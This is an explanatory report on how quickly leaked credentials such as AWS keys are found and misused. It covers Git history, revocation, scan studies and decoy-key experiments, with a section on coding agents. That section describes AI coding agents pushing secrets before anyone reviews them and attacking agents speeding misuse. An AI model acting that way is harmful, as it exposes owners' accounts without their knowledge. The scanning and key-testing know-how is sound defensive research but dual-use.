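# How quickly leaked credentials are exploited, and what that means for responding when an AI agent leaks one

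## What happens between a leak and its misuse

A credential, or secret, is a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to a service. Passwords are the familiar kind, but programs mostly use API keys, tokens and private keys. A program sends an API key or token with each request so that an online service can identify the account to serve and bill, and uses a private key to prove its identity cryptographically. The service checks only that the holder has the string, so a stranger who copies a working API key can do whatever the owner's program could do with it until the service stops accepting the key.

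Most programs rely on other services and need credentials to use them. A web shop charges cards through a payment company, keeps its orders in a database and runs on rented computers, and each of those services requires proof that a request comes from a customer. Because the program runs unattended, a developer has to put the credential somewhere the program can read it. Often that is a file next to the code, and the code often goes to GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, where anyone can read a public repository (a project's folder of files). A credential leaks when it becomes readable by people who should not have it, and a leaked credential is called live if the service still accepts it.

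### How a credential gets into public code

Most credentials leak through ordinary mistakes. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* describes developers who write a key straight into the source code for a local test ("hard-coding" it) and forget to remove it, upload a configuration file along with everything else, or paste a real key into an example in a project's documentation. Credentials also leak through comments and bug reports, sometimes in a screenshot. GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* adds badly configured cloud storage and logs, where a program may have recorded the key it was using. When the security researcher Sharon Brizinov counted which files had leaked working credentials, the most common was .env, a configuration file meant to keep settings and passwords out of the code.

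Experienced developers leak credentials too. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) compared about 95,000 GitHub repositories that had leaked credentials with about 100,000 chosen at random, and found no meaningful difference in how active the projects were or how experienced their contributors were. One developer who had pushed cloud credentials for a European government agency's website said they had nearly ten years of experience. Some leaks did come from misunderstanding, such as the 58 credentials the study found inside .gitignore files, whose only purpose is to list the files that should stay out of the repository. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues) surveyed 109 developers in 2021 and found that 30.3% had encountered a leak in their own projects. The paper also notes that GitHub itself once published the private key of its production servers in a public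 repository.

### Why deleting the line does not undo the leak

Nearly all of this code passes through Git, a program that keeps every version of a project. A developer saves work as a commit, a snapshot of the files that also records which commit came before it. Git labels each commit with a hash, a long hexadecimal number computed from the contents. Commits stay on the developer's machine until the developer pushes (uploads) them to a server such as GitHub's, so a credential committed to a public repository leaks when the developer pushes it. The chain of commits is the repository's history, and anyone who clones (copies) the repository normally gets that history too.

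Deleting the line with the key and pushing again only adds a newer snapshot. The older snapshot still contains the key, and a single standard command displays it.

Rewriting the history is a more thorough way to remove a leaked credential, but it also fails. Brizinov tested this in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* (2025). He pushed a file containing a made-up password, moved the branch back to the previous commit and force-pushed, which makes GitHub overwrite its version of the branch with the developer's. A fresh clone showed no trace of the password, but GitHub's website still displayed the old commit to anyone who entered the first four hexadecimal digits of its hash. There are 65,536 possible combinations to try.

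Outsiders can look up the hash of a removed commit instead of guessing it. GitHub publishes a live feed of public activity, which a volunteer project called GH Archive stores. A force push that removes a commit appears there as a push containing zero commits, along with the removed commit's hash, so trying to hide a mistake this way shows others where to look. Brizinov went through every such event since 2020 and found thousands of credentials that still worked. One gave administrator access to all the repositories of Istio, a widely used open-source networking project, whose team revoked it quickly once told.

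GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that an administrator can purge GitHub's own cached copies, but nobody can purge other people's clones. A colleague who pulls and pushes from an old clone puts the credential back, and anyone with an old clone can compare it with the cleaned version to see what was removed. Deleting the repository doesn't solve the problem either. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (Leon, 2024) showed that a deleted repository's data can remain reachable through GitHub's network of copies. GitHub advises revoking the credential first, after which cleaning up the history may not be worth the effort.

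### Deleting, revoking, rotating and expiring

Suppose a developer pushes an access key for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to a public repository at noon and deletes the line at 12:05. The key still works, because deleting the line changes nothing at AWS.

At 12:30 the developer logs in to AWS and sets the key to inactive. That is revocation: the issuing service refuses the credential from now on. Ilac, in *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users*, explains that an owner can reverse this step if something breaks, whereas deleting the key at AWS is final. (The word "delete" causes trouble here. Deleting a key at the service that issued it revokes it. Deleting the text of the key from a repository does not.)

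Rotation means issuing a new credential, moving systems over to it and revoking the old one. Ilac describes the routine version in five steps: creating a second key, updating every application to use it, setting the old key to inactive, checking that everything still runs, and deleting the old key. This order suits planned maintenance because nothing stops working, but it is dangerous after a leak because the exposed key keeps working until every application has been updated. *Leaked and Still Live* (2026), by Truffle Security, a company that makes leak-detection software, therefore puts invalidating the exposed key first, before creating the new key and updating the applications. The owner's own systems may fail in the meantime.

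AWS also issues temporary credentials, which expire without anyone having to act. They can last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS stops recognising them (*Temporary security credentials in IAM*). If the developer had pushed one with ten minutes left on it, the exposure would have ended at 12:10, even if nobody had noticed the leak. AWS accepts an ordinary long-term key until somebody revokes it, and many owners never do. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 credentials leaked on GitHub and found that about three quarters still worked after 31 days.

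### Two clocks

Two clocks start at the leak, one for outsiders and one for the owner.

Before outsiders can misuse a leaked credential, they have to find it, usually with a scanner, a program that searches published text for credentials. Attackers, security companies and the platforms themselves all run scanners. Many services give their keys a recognisable format, which makes them easy to search for. The identifier of a long-term AWS key starts with AKIA, for instance, and a Google key with AIza. Meli and colleagues showed that with one ordinary GitHub account, and within GitHub's limits on the number of searches, they could see about 99% of the new files that matched their queries.

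The scanner next tests the key by sending the service a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account the key belongs to. The reply shows whether the key still works. Only after this test does anyone use the key to rent servers, read a database or publish a tampered version of a software package. How quickly the harm grows depends on what the key opens. A thief who mines cryptocurrency on rented servers adds to the bill every hour, while one who copies a customer database may need to succeed only once. The time to first use is the time between the leak and an outsider's first attempt to use the credential, and the test counts as an attempt.

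The owner of a leaked credential has to detect the leak, decide what to do and revoke the credential. The owner may learn of the leak from their own scanner, a stranger's email or the issuer. AWS, for example, notifies customers whose keys it finds exposed, and the notice includes when AWS detected the exposure or sent the warning. The leak happened before that time, and outsiders have been able to find and use the key since the leak.

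Deciding how to respond is often difficult. The person who gets the alert may not know which systems use the key, or may lack permission to revoke it. The published advice also conflicts. GitGuardian, another company that sells leak detection, says in one guide to revoke a compromised credential first and replace it afterwards, but in another it warns teams against rotating a secret before they understand what that might break. Revoking first looks right for a key in a public repository, because an outage shows the owner which system needs a new key, while a stranger's use of the leaked key may go unnoticed. Checking what might break first makes more sense for a password in a private chat that a few colleagues could read, because outsiders may not have had much chance to find it yet.

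A leaked key can keep working after its owner deletes it. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that Google's servers around the world register a deletion gradually, so some kept accepting a deleted key for up to 23 minutes. At AWS, the delay was about four seconds. The response time therefore runs from the leak until the key stops working, not just until the owner deletes it.

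The owner is safe only if they respond before anyone else uses the leaked key. If an outsider has only tested the key, revoking it still prevents damage, but the owner can no longer assume that nothing happened. AWS includes a review of account activity among its steps after an exposure. This review matters because an intruder whose stolen key has enough permissions can create more keys, which keep working after the owner revokes the first.

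Coding agents can delay the owner's response to a leak. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and commits changes with little or no step-by-step human approval. It can read a configuration file, copy a key into the code and push the result before anyone has looked at it, leaving the key exposed without the owner's knowledge. Attackers can use AI too. An attacking agent, which finds and tries credentials or carries out other steps of an intrusion, could shorten the time between a leak and its misuse.

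### What "time to exploitation" can mean

The time attackers take to exploit a leaked credential depends heavily on where the measurement starts and stops, although writers on security often quote a single figure. The key in the earlier example was pushed at noon. In one possible sequence, a scanner begins its next sweep of GitHub at 12:04 and tests the key at 12:05, somebody rents servers with it at 14:00, and the bill reaches $10,000 by midnight. The "time to exploitation" could then correctly be given as five minutes (from the leak to the first test), one minute (from the start of the sweep to that test), two hours (from the leak to the server rental), or twelve hours (from the leak to the $10,000 loss).

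The choice of starting point matters most for old leaks. If a developer pushed a credential in 2020 and Brizinov's program found it in 2025, discovery took five years measured from the leak, but only as long as the program needed to reach the credential measured from the start of the search. The time from the leak is the useful number for an owner deciding how fast to respond. The time from the start of a search better indicates how quickly an attacker can work through a collection of material they already have.

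The end point causes more confusion in practice. GitHub has written that secrets in the wrong hands are typically "exploited in seconds", without defining exploitation. Meli and colleagues pushed a known string to GitHub once a minute for a day and found that it took a median of 20 seconds to appear in search results. That is the time to discovery, and the string gave access to nothing, so the test could not measure exploitation. Truffle Security warns that owners have about five minutes on GitHub, but this refers to scanners picking up a key, which also happens before any damage. Krause and colleagues recount that Toyota invalidated a key to customer data more than five years after it became public in 2017. That is a response time, and it doesn't show when an outsider first used the key, or whether one did.

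Scans of public repositories can count leaked credentials. If researchers also test each credential with its issuer, they can tell how many still work and, by testing again later, how long owners take to revoke them. Meli and colleagues chose on ethical grounds not to test the keys they found, so they could not establish which ones worked. Testing isn't always possible, because researchers can't tell what many passwords and private keys open. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the critical secrets it detects have no automatic validity check. Neither scanning nor testing shows whether a thief has used a credential.

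Decoy credentials, also called honeytokens or canaries, fill part of that gap. Researchers plant credentials that look real and raise an alarm when someone tries them. Because the researchers know exactly when they pushed a decoy, they can measure the time to first use directly. They can't measure harm, because the decoy gives access to nothing of value and the person trying it may work for a security company checking the leak rather than be a thief. Truffle Security also notes that some scanners recognise common AWS decoys and avoid them, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody was looking.

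Reports of real attacks describe the harm and sometimes the order of events. They cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and the investigators may not know when the credential leaked. Studies of coding agents count how often these systems put credentials where outsiders can read them, but do not measure how soon those credentials are misused.

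## Scans of public code: how many credentials leak and how long they keep working

There was almost no reliable count of leaked credentials before Meli and colleagues searched GitHub for them in 2017 and 2018. The closest earlier peer-reviewed study looked for AWS keys in 84 repositories. Companies that publish counts today use much the same method as Meli's team, though many also test whether each credential still works.

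### The first large measurement

The team used two sources. From 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018, they continually queried GitHub's search service, which returned new files almost as soon as developers pushed them. For older code, they used a Google-hosted copy of GitHub's openly licensed projects from 4 April 2018. It held 3.4 million repositories, about 13% of the public total. Only 3.5% of the credentials appeared in both sources.

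The researchers opened accounts at popular services and created ten sets of credentials at each to see whether the keys shared a recognisable format they could search for. Keys from eleven platforms did. An AWS key identifier, for example, is always AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. The team also searched for four kinds of private key, which start with a standard header line. They left out passwords because a password can be almost any string.

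A string can have the right format and still be a placeholder from a tutorial, so the team added three filters. The first calculated each string's Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness (H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each character), and rejected strings more than three standard deviations from the average for that type of key. The second rejected strings containing a common English word of five letters or more. The third rejected strings with runs of at least four repeated or consecutive characters, such as AAAA or ABCD. Together the filters removed only about 1% of the matches, so an attacker could skip them and try every match.

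The search found 201,642 distinct credentials in more than 100,000 repositories. The team did not test any of them, so it read a sample of 240 in context and estimated that 89% of the collection was sensitive, meaning leaked by mistake and posing a risk. Some services require two strings, such as an identifier and a matching secret, but developers usually leaked both. For every such service, at least 80% of the newly pushed files with one string had the other within five lines of it.

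Meli and colleagues also checked whether owners removed the leaked credentials, looking at each newly found one every hour for a day and then once a day. About 6% had disappeared from the current version of the repository after an hour, just over 12% after a day and 19% after 16 days. None of the owners who removed a credential but kept the repository had rewritten its history.

Deleting a key from a file doesn't revoke it, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly owners notice a leak than of how long keys keep working. Most owners who reacted within the 16 days did so on the first day, but a scanner could be faster. In the team's test of GitHub's search, the slowest file took a little over four minutes to appear.

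### How many credentials leak now

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

The total depends heavily on how GitGuardian counts. It looks for "specific" secrets, which match the format of a known service, and "generic" ones, such as passwords and private keys, which it recognises partly from the surrounding code. It uses a machine-learning filter to remove strings that only look like secrets, and it excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates, which an automated program may have produced.

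The company improved this filter for the 2026 report and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which changed the earlier totals. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) put the 2024 figure at 23.8 million. Growth of 34% to 28.65 million implies a revised figure of about 21.4 million. Comparing the two published totals directly gives growth of 21% instead. GitHub's own figure for 2024 is more than 39 million leaked secrets across its platform.

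Differences this large are unsurprising, because scanners vary widely in what they recognise. When Meli and colleagues ran the newly pushed credentials they had collected through TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, the version available at the time detected only a quarter of them.

Much of the growth in leaked secrets in 2025 came from the growth of GitHub itself. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, while the number of leaked secrets rose by about a third, so the rate fell slightly, from roughly 15.7 secrets per thousand commits to 14.8. Attackers who search all public commits still had more secrets to find than the year before. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the average rate over the year but accounted for under 1% of all leaks.

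The 28.65 million total also includes credentials that may not work. About 45% are generic secrets, which GitGuardian has no automatic way to test. Even where testing is possible, the share that works can be small. GitGuardian also scanned GitLab servers and Docker registries (stores of packaged software) that organisations run themselves and had accidentally left open to the internet. It found 80,000 credentials, of which about 10,000 worked.

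Private code contains credentials more often than public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025, and in 32.2% of internal ones, which only members of an organisation can read. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because many public repositories are small personal projects that may never have needed a credential, while internal repositories hold code that businesses run on. But the gap is large, and GitGuardian plausibly attributes it to people taking less care when they think only colleagues will see the code.

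Inside organisations, credentials also leak through tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while trying to fix something. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded arose entirely in such tools rather than in code.

Scanners that monitor public GitHub can't reach a credential in an internal repository, so its owner has more time to respond, but a breach can suddenly expose it. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 28,000 repositories from an internal server of the software company Red Hat, affecting about 800 customer organisations, and said it had used credentials in them to get into customers' systems.

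### How long leaked credentials keep working

Researchers must test the same credentials more than once to measure how long they keep working. Three projects have done this, each starting with a different group of credentials.

| Source | Credentials tested again | Time elapsed | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 new leaks on GitHub | 31 days from the leak | 74% |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub leaks confirmed live in 2022 | About 2 to 3 years (January 2025) | Nearly 70% |
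| GitGuardian | The same group | About 3 to 4 years (January 2026) | Over 64% |
| Truffle Security | 22,000 live credentials of all ages on GitLab and Bitbucket | 6 months from the scan | 80.9% |

More credentials survived six months in Truffle Security's study than survived one month in Leon's, because the two studies started with different credentials. Leon followed new leaks, and owners who revoked a key mostly did so within the first three days. Truffle Security started with credentials that were still live on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025. Some of those had been public for many years, so the owners most likely to revoke their keys had already done so before the study began.

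The 80.9% is also discouraging because Truffle Security had reported the credentials to their owners and issuers after the first scan. Nearly two thirds of the developers had not tried to fix the leak. The most common failed fix, found in a third of the repositories with live secrets, was to overwrite the file but leave the key working.

GitGuardian's group is the best long-run evidence because the company fixed the group in 2022 and then tracked the same credentials over time. Only a little over 30% of them had stopped working after two to three years, while about a quarter of Leon's keys stopped working in the first month. Together, these results suggest that owners revoke a leaked credential within days or hardly at all. The two groups contain different credentials, so they can't be joined into one curve, but both fit this pattern.

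After the early losses, the decline is slow. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the share of GitGuardian's cohort that still worked fell by about six percentage points, so roughly 9% of the credentials working at the start of the year had stopped by the end. At that pace, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining credentials to stop working.

GitGuardian does not say how many credentials the cohort contains. It includes only credentials that worked when first tested, so it leaves out every credential that nobody could test and every one that an owner or issuer had revoked before GitGuardian's first check. This makes very fast revocation look rarer than it is. The result is that nearly 70% of the secrets exposed in 2022 and known to have worked still worked three years later. GitGuardian has also wrongly stated this as 70% of all secrets exposed in 2022.

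### Why the age of live credentials misleads

The largest count of live credentials comes from Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company searched a copy of 224 million public repositories, containing 58 billion files, that others had assembled to train language models. The copying ended on 7 August 2025. On 27 and 28 July 2026, Truffle Security tested the candidate credentials with the services that had issued them, and 543,699 worked. The count excludes leaked credentials that had stopped working before the test.

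The copy contains no commit history, so the company dated each leak by the last change to the file containing the credential. If the same credential appeared in several files, it used the earliest date. A later edit to the file makes a leak look newer than it is, so the ages are more likely too low than too high. The median age was 784 days, and a tenth of the credentials had been public for more than 6.3 years. The oldest, an AWS key, was in a file last changed in November 2009.

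Truffle Security measured only credentials that nobody had revoked, so its sample excludes every quick response. Because of this survivorship bias, the 784-day figure is not an estimate of how long owners typically take to revoke a leaked credential.

The median age of the live credentials a scan finds doesn't show how quickly owners usually revoke leaked ones. Suppose developers leak 1,000 credentials a year for ten years, evenly spread, and owners revoke 700 of each year's 1,000 within a week and never revoke the other 300. A scan at the end of the ten years finds about 3,000 live credentials with a median age of five years, although the typical owner took less than a week. If nobody ever revoked anything, the scan would find 10,000 live credentials, and their median age would also be five years.

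The real median depends a good deal on how fast GitHub has grown. Faster growth makes a larger share of the leaks recent, which lowers the median even if owners behave exactly as before. The tests also took place nearly a year after the copying ended, so every credential in the sample was at least about 354 days old. The scan therefore provides no data on the first hours and days after a leak, when a fast response would matter most.

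GitGuardian's cohort avoids most of this problem because credentials that owners later revoked stay in the denominator. More than half of the cohort's credentials were still live after three years, so their median lifetime was longer than that. Treating Truffle Security's 784 days as a time to revocation would therefore understate how long these credentials kept working.

Survivorship also affects the trend that Truffle Security reports. To adjust for GitHub's growth, the company divided the number of live credentials from each year by the number of files last changed that year. The result rose from 3.72 live credentials per million files for 2014 to 9.54 for 2022 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. The company presents this as a rising leak rate, but all the tests took place in July 2026, when owners had had twelve years to revoke a key from 2014 and only about one to revoke a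 key from 2025. The recent years would therefore look worse even if developers had leaked credentials at a constant rate.

Rough arithmetic suggests that old keys gradually ceasing to work could account for most of the rise. If the true leak rate never changed and 9% of the surviving credentials stopped working each year, as in GitGuardian's cohort during 2025, a density of 11.62 for 2025 would correspond to about 4.3 for 2014, not far above the actual 3.72. The estimate is rough because the 9% comes from one year and one group of credentials.

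GitGuardian's counts don't show clearly whether leaks are becoming more common for a given amount of code. The company describes the number of secrets per repository as stable in recent years, and the rate per commit fell slightly in 2025. But the share of public repositories with at least one secret rose from 4.61% in its 2025 report to 5.6% in its 2026 report, though the company changed its filter between the two. Truffle Security's figures probably reflect some real increase, but the chart doesn't show how large it is.

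### Keys that ordinary scans miss

These counts leave out credentials that never appear in a repository. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) looked for credentials on about 10 million websites. They used TruffleHog to search a September 2025 archive of everything a browser loads when it opens a site's front page, including scripts that arrive after the page itself. They then tested the results with 14 services, including AWS, Stripe, GitHub and OpenAI.

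Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 were live credentials. Most of the rest were never credentials. For example, one kind of GitHub token is a 40-character string that looks just like the tracking identifiers common on the web. But many of the rejected AWS and Stripe candidates were well-formed keys that were already revoked. The live credentials appeared on 9,804 websites, because sites often load the same script from an outside company. One live credential gave the highest level of access to several AWS services at a bank that regulators class as critical to the global financial system.

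Many of these keys become public only when a developer publishes the site. Developers commonly use a build tool to pack a site's scripts into one large file called a bundle. The source code may contain only the name of a setting, such as API_KEY, with the value stored safely on the server. If the build tool is misconfigured, it copies the value into the bundle, which every visitor's browser downloads. A scan of the repository would not find the key. Demir and colleagues found 84% of the exposures in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles made by popular build tools.

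The researchers then looked for the same keys in older recordings. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average, and the longest for 60 months, the limit of the search. Survivorship bias again affects the average, because it includes only keys that still worked in September 2025 and excludes those that owners had revoked earlier. It also counts exposure only up to the scan, and many keys stayed online afterwards.

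Demir and colleagues then warned the owners. They sent 9,746 emails, of which 58% bounced, and reached about 70% of the organisations. Within 14 days, the number of credentials exposed on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting totals differ because some services blocked the researchers' tests.) After 172 days, 660 still worked, so owners or issuers had disabled 44%. By then the number exposed on websites had risen again to 1,019, which the researchers attributed to owners accidentally re-exposing keys.

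The warnings prompted many owners to act, though the study had no comparison group of owners who weren't warned. Many of the warned owners did the wrong thing first. Results varied widely by service. Within two weeks, 55% of the AWS keys had stopped working, but only one Telegram key had.

Of the 53 owners who acknowledged the report, 39 had not known about the exposure. Others had known but thought the key was harmless. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys, first told the researchers that the exposed GitHub credentials could only read public code. The credentials could change everything in the developer's repositories, and the developer revoked them promptly after checking.

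Scanners sometimes find a credential without recognising what it gives access to. GitHub lets organisations create Apps, programs that act on their repositories automatically, and each App proves its identity with a private key that looks like any other. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Ayrey describes one that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had left in a public repository. Standard scanners would have labelled it a generic private key. Anyone who found it would have had to combine it with an App number from another file to discover that it gave administrative control over the repositories of one of the agency's GitHub organisations.

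*Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian examined more than 500,000 leaked RSA private keys and found 4,802 that appeared in a GitHub context next to an App ID. Of these, 474 still worked. Nearly three quarters of the affected Apps could read private code, 207 could change it, and 44 had admin rights over a whole organisation. The key for one App, installed at about 300 organisations, had leaked in January 2024.

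Only 10% of these keys worked, compared with over 64% of GitGuardian's 2022 cohort. That cohort included only credentials that had worked when first tested, but nobody knows how many of the 4,802 keys ever worked, or how many belonged to Apps that their makers had since deleted. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that owners of GitHub Apps are better at revoking keys.

GitHub App keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten one works until somebody deletes it. Mascellino describes a testing tool whose key leaked in 2020 and still works, although nobody has maintained the project for three years. Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site, do expire. GitGuardian and Google matched more than 40,000 leaked private keys to 140,000 certificates, of which only about 2,600 were valid by September 2025. Boneff, Ferry and Tao report that a fifth of the valid certificates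 had been exposed for more than two years. Expiry helps less if the owner renews a certificate with the same leaked key, which they warn makes the danger worse.

### Who publishes the scans, and what they leave out

Most of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* (McDaniel, 2026) uses the 28.65 million figure to promote a monitoring product. McDaniel, a GitGuardian employee, also wrote *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article that promotes automated rotation. Truffle Security, which develops TruffleHog, has complained that GitHub doesn't let outside scanners take part in push protection, GitHub's check that blocks uploads containing recognised credentials. Truffle Security's findings about what that check misses support its complaint.

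Some of these figures are more reliable than others. GitGuardian's total of 28.65 million depends on its own judgement of what counts as a secret, and outsiders can't repeat the count because the company can't reasonably publish the secrets. The number of live credentials is more reliable because the issuing service determines whether a key works. Academic researchers have also found keys that stayed exposed for months and owners who left them working after a warning, although Demir and colleagues relied on TruffleHog to find the keys.

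A live credential may not be dangerous. Truffle Security counted 33,343 live Google API keys. It notes that a key for Google Maps, which developers are meant to put on web pages, starts with the same characters as a key for Google's paid AI models. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of live secrets can do little harm because they only give access to test systems or trivial data. Scan counts can also be too low, because every scan misses credentials in formats it doesn't recognise.

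The largest gap in these scans is that they can't show whether anyone misused a key. Only the issuing service, and sometimes the key's owner, can read the logs that record who has used it. For example, GitGuardian could establish only that a leaked App key belonging to the software company BuildBuddy worked. After GitGuardian reported the leak, BuildBuddy shut the App down, checked for malicious use and found no sign of it.

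A leaked key that still works after four years in public could have been exploited the whole time. When a thief runs up a large bill, the owner has a reason to revoke the key, which then drops out of later counts of live credentials, so those counts may include fewer keys abused this way. But an intruder who quietly reads a database gives the owner no such reason to revoke the key.

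## Experiments with decoy credentials: how soon outsiders try a leaked key

Scans can't show whether anyone has used a leaked key, so some researchers leak decoys and log attempts to use them. Security researcher Rami McCarthy's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) lists eleven such experiments published between 2020 and 2024, most of them with AWS keys left on GitHub.

### How a decoy works

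*Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (2018) describes the whole mechanism. Bourke and Grzelak worked on security at the software company Atlassian. Their tool creates an ordinary AWS key and attaches a rule that denies every action on every resource. It saves the key's identifier in a database, along with where the key will be placed and whom to alert. The researcher then leaves the key somewhere a thief might look.

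Anyone who tries the key gets an error message, but AWS still logs the failed call. A small program searches the log for identifiers stored in the database. When it finds one, it sends an alert with the saved note, the attempted action, and the caller's IP address and user agent (text a program sends to identify itself). If a different key is left in each place, the alert also shows where the caller found the key.

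Thinkst's free Canarytokens service supplies decoy AWS keys to people without an AWS account. Thinkst warns that Amazon's logging can delay an alert by 2 to 30 minutes. A researcher who used the alert email's arrival time instead of the logged time of the call would therefore overestimate how long outsiders take to try a key.

A key with no rights is safe to plant, but most people who try it soon give up, so researchers learn little about what a thief would have done next. Some researchers give the key limited or even broad rights in an AWS account that holds nothing of value. This lets them see more of the attack, but they have to watch the account closely to keep the attacker from running up a bill.

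Recording a call made with a decoy key is easier than identifying the caller. GetCallerIdentity, the harmless command that scanners usually send to test an AWS key, made up a quarter of all calls with the GitHub keys in Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023). Datadog's *TruffleHog user agent observed in AWS* points out that the scanner TruffleHog uses this command to check keys, and that both attackers and companies looking for their own leaks use TruffleHog. Researchers therefore rely on other clues, such as the IP address and what the caller does after the test.

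### Public code, from 2018 to 2026

Bourke and Grzelak planted new keys every half hour for about a week on two sites they did not name. On one, a Git hosting service, outsiders used 82% of the keys. Each of those keys was first tried 30 minutes after it went up, give or take 15 seconds. The researchers took this regularity as a sign of automation, and suspected that the site's search function needed about half an hour to list new material. If so, the site caused the delay, and the scanners could have tried the keys sooner had the search function listed them faster.

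Later experiments on GitHub found shorter times. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes a caller who requested lists of servers, users and permissions, all within four minutes of the leak. The researchers then leaked a key with different rights. Within a minute somebody had sent more than 1,000 requests to start servers of the largest size available, and AWS suspended the account. The calls came from 547 IP addresses, but Comparitech thinks the attackers used proxies, so there may have been far fewer attackers than addresses.

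Orca Security, a cloud security company, published a decoy key on GitHub and recorded its first use two minutes later. Most callers made a few checks and stopped. The most persistent, a pair of IP addresses in Mumbai that Orca thinks belonged to one actor, first appeared about five minutes after publication and tried to access data. The five-minute figure is probably more useful for judging danger than the two-minute figure in Orca's summary. Orca also removed the key in a new commit but left it in the repository's history, where some callers, though fewer, still used it.

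The most detailed account of a single attacker is *CloudKeys in the Air* (2023), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a campaign that Unit 42 calls EleKtra-Leak and believes had been running since at least December 2020. The attacker's programs continually copied public GitHub repositories and searched them for AWS keys. The programs also seemed to keep a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys suspiciously often, which came to include Unit 42's own account.

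To get past this list, Unit 42 automatically created new AWS accounts with random details. It copied a randomly chosen public repository, committed a key to a random file and immediately deleted it, as a developer who noticed the mistake might. The attacker found the key in the repository's history and used it within five minutes of the leak. When the researchers encoded their keys in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits, nobody found them, although some scanners can decode Base64.

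AWS automatically restricts keys that it finds exposed on GitHub, so Unit 42 kept removing the restriction to see the rest of the attack. The attacker's program surveyed the account and started large servers in one AWS region after another, making more than 400 calls in seven minutes. The servers mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace. Unit 42 then monitored the pool of miners that these servers had joined and counted 474 separate miners between 30 August and 6 October 2023. Most of them were probably servers rented at other victims' expense.

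Reports give the average time to a first attempt less often than the fastest. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* gives both for an experiment in which the security company Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited rights on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. One caller looked up how much the account was spending. Another made nine calls to see which AI models it could reach, and callers later made hundreds of attempts to run such models at Entro's expense.

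Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) is the newest experiment and has the clearest design. The company put a live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories. It made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period, and then made it private again. The first outsider tried a key after six minutes, and most first attempts came at around eight minutes. Nobody outside AWS tried any of the keys that were public for only 60 seconds.

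Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation with two IP addresses accounted for 126 of these uses, across 32 repositories, and only checked that the keys worked. A TruffleHog user checked one key in each of eight repositories. The remaining five uses came from a single machine, which listed the servers and databases behind two of the keys. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repositories were hidden again.

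The eight-minute figure covers only the keys that somebody tried. Even if the three callers never overlapped, they reached at most 42 repositories, so at least 33 of the 75 keys went unused. Fifteen of the unused keys were public for only one minute, but at least 18 were public for longer. Outsiders may have seen some of these without testing them. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about nine of the repositories, but none of the recorded uses could be traced to GitGuardian.

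The 2026 result, like the older ones, shows that scanners reach new code on GitHub in minutes. It doesn't show that they have become faster, since in 2023 Orca had already recorded a use after two minutes. But the experiments differ too much to show a trend.

A delay in GitHub's feed of public activity may explain why nobody came before the sixth minute. In the discussion *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, the study's author agreed with readers that scanners were probably watching that feed. According to GitHub's *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018), the feed has run at least five minutes behind since July 2018. GitHub's newer documentation, however, gives a delay of between 30 seconds, at best, and six hours. Whoever tried Orca's key after two minutes may have used a faster route, such as GitHub's search, where the test strings of Meli and colleagues appeared after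 a median of 20 seconds. It is therefore unsafe to count on a six-minute grace period.

### Other places

Results outside GitHub vary much more. On the second site in Bourke and Grzelak's experiment, a text-sharing service, outsiders tried only 9% of the keys within the week, and none in the first 12 hours. Each text was viewed about 60 times within a few minutes, so somebody was probably copying the keys at once and testing them much later, or never.

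Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, saw a similar delay on an online shop with roughly 1,000 visitors a day. Pack, an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, hid a decoy in the site's source code, and someone first tested it three days later. A decoy that Pack put on GitHub triggered alerts within minutes.

McCarthy also posted decoy credentials on GitLab, a smaller competitor of GitHub, and nobody tried them for a week. He suggests that attackers go where most of the victims are, and that GitHub's activity feed makes their work easier.

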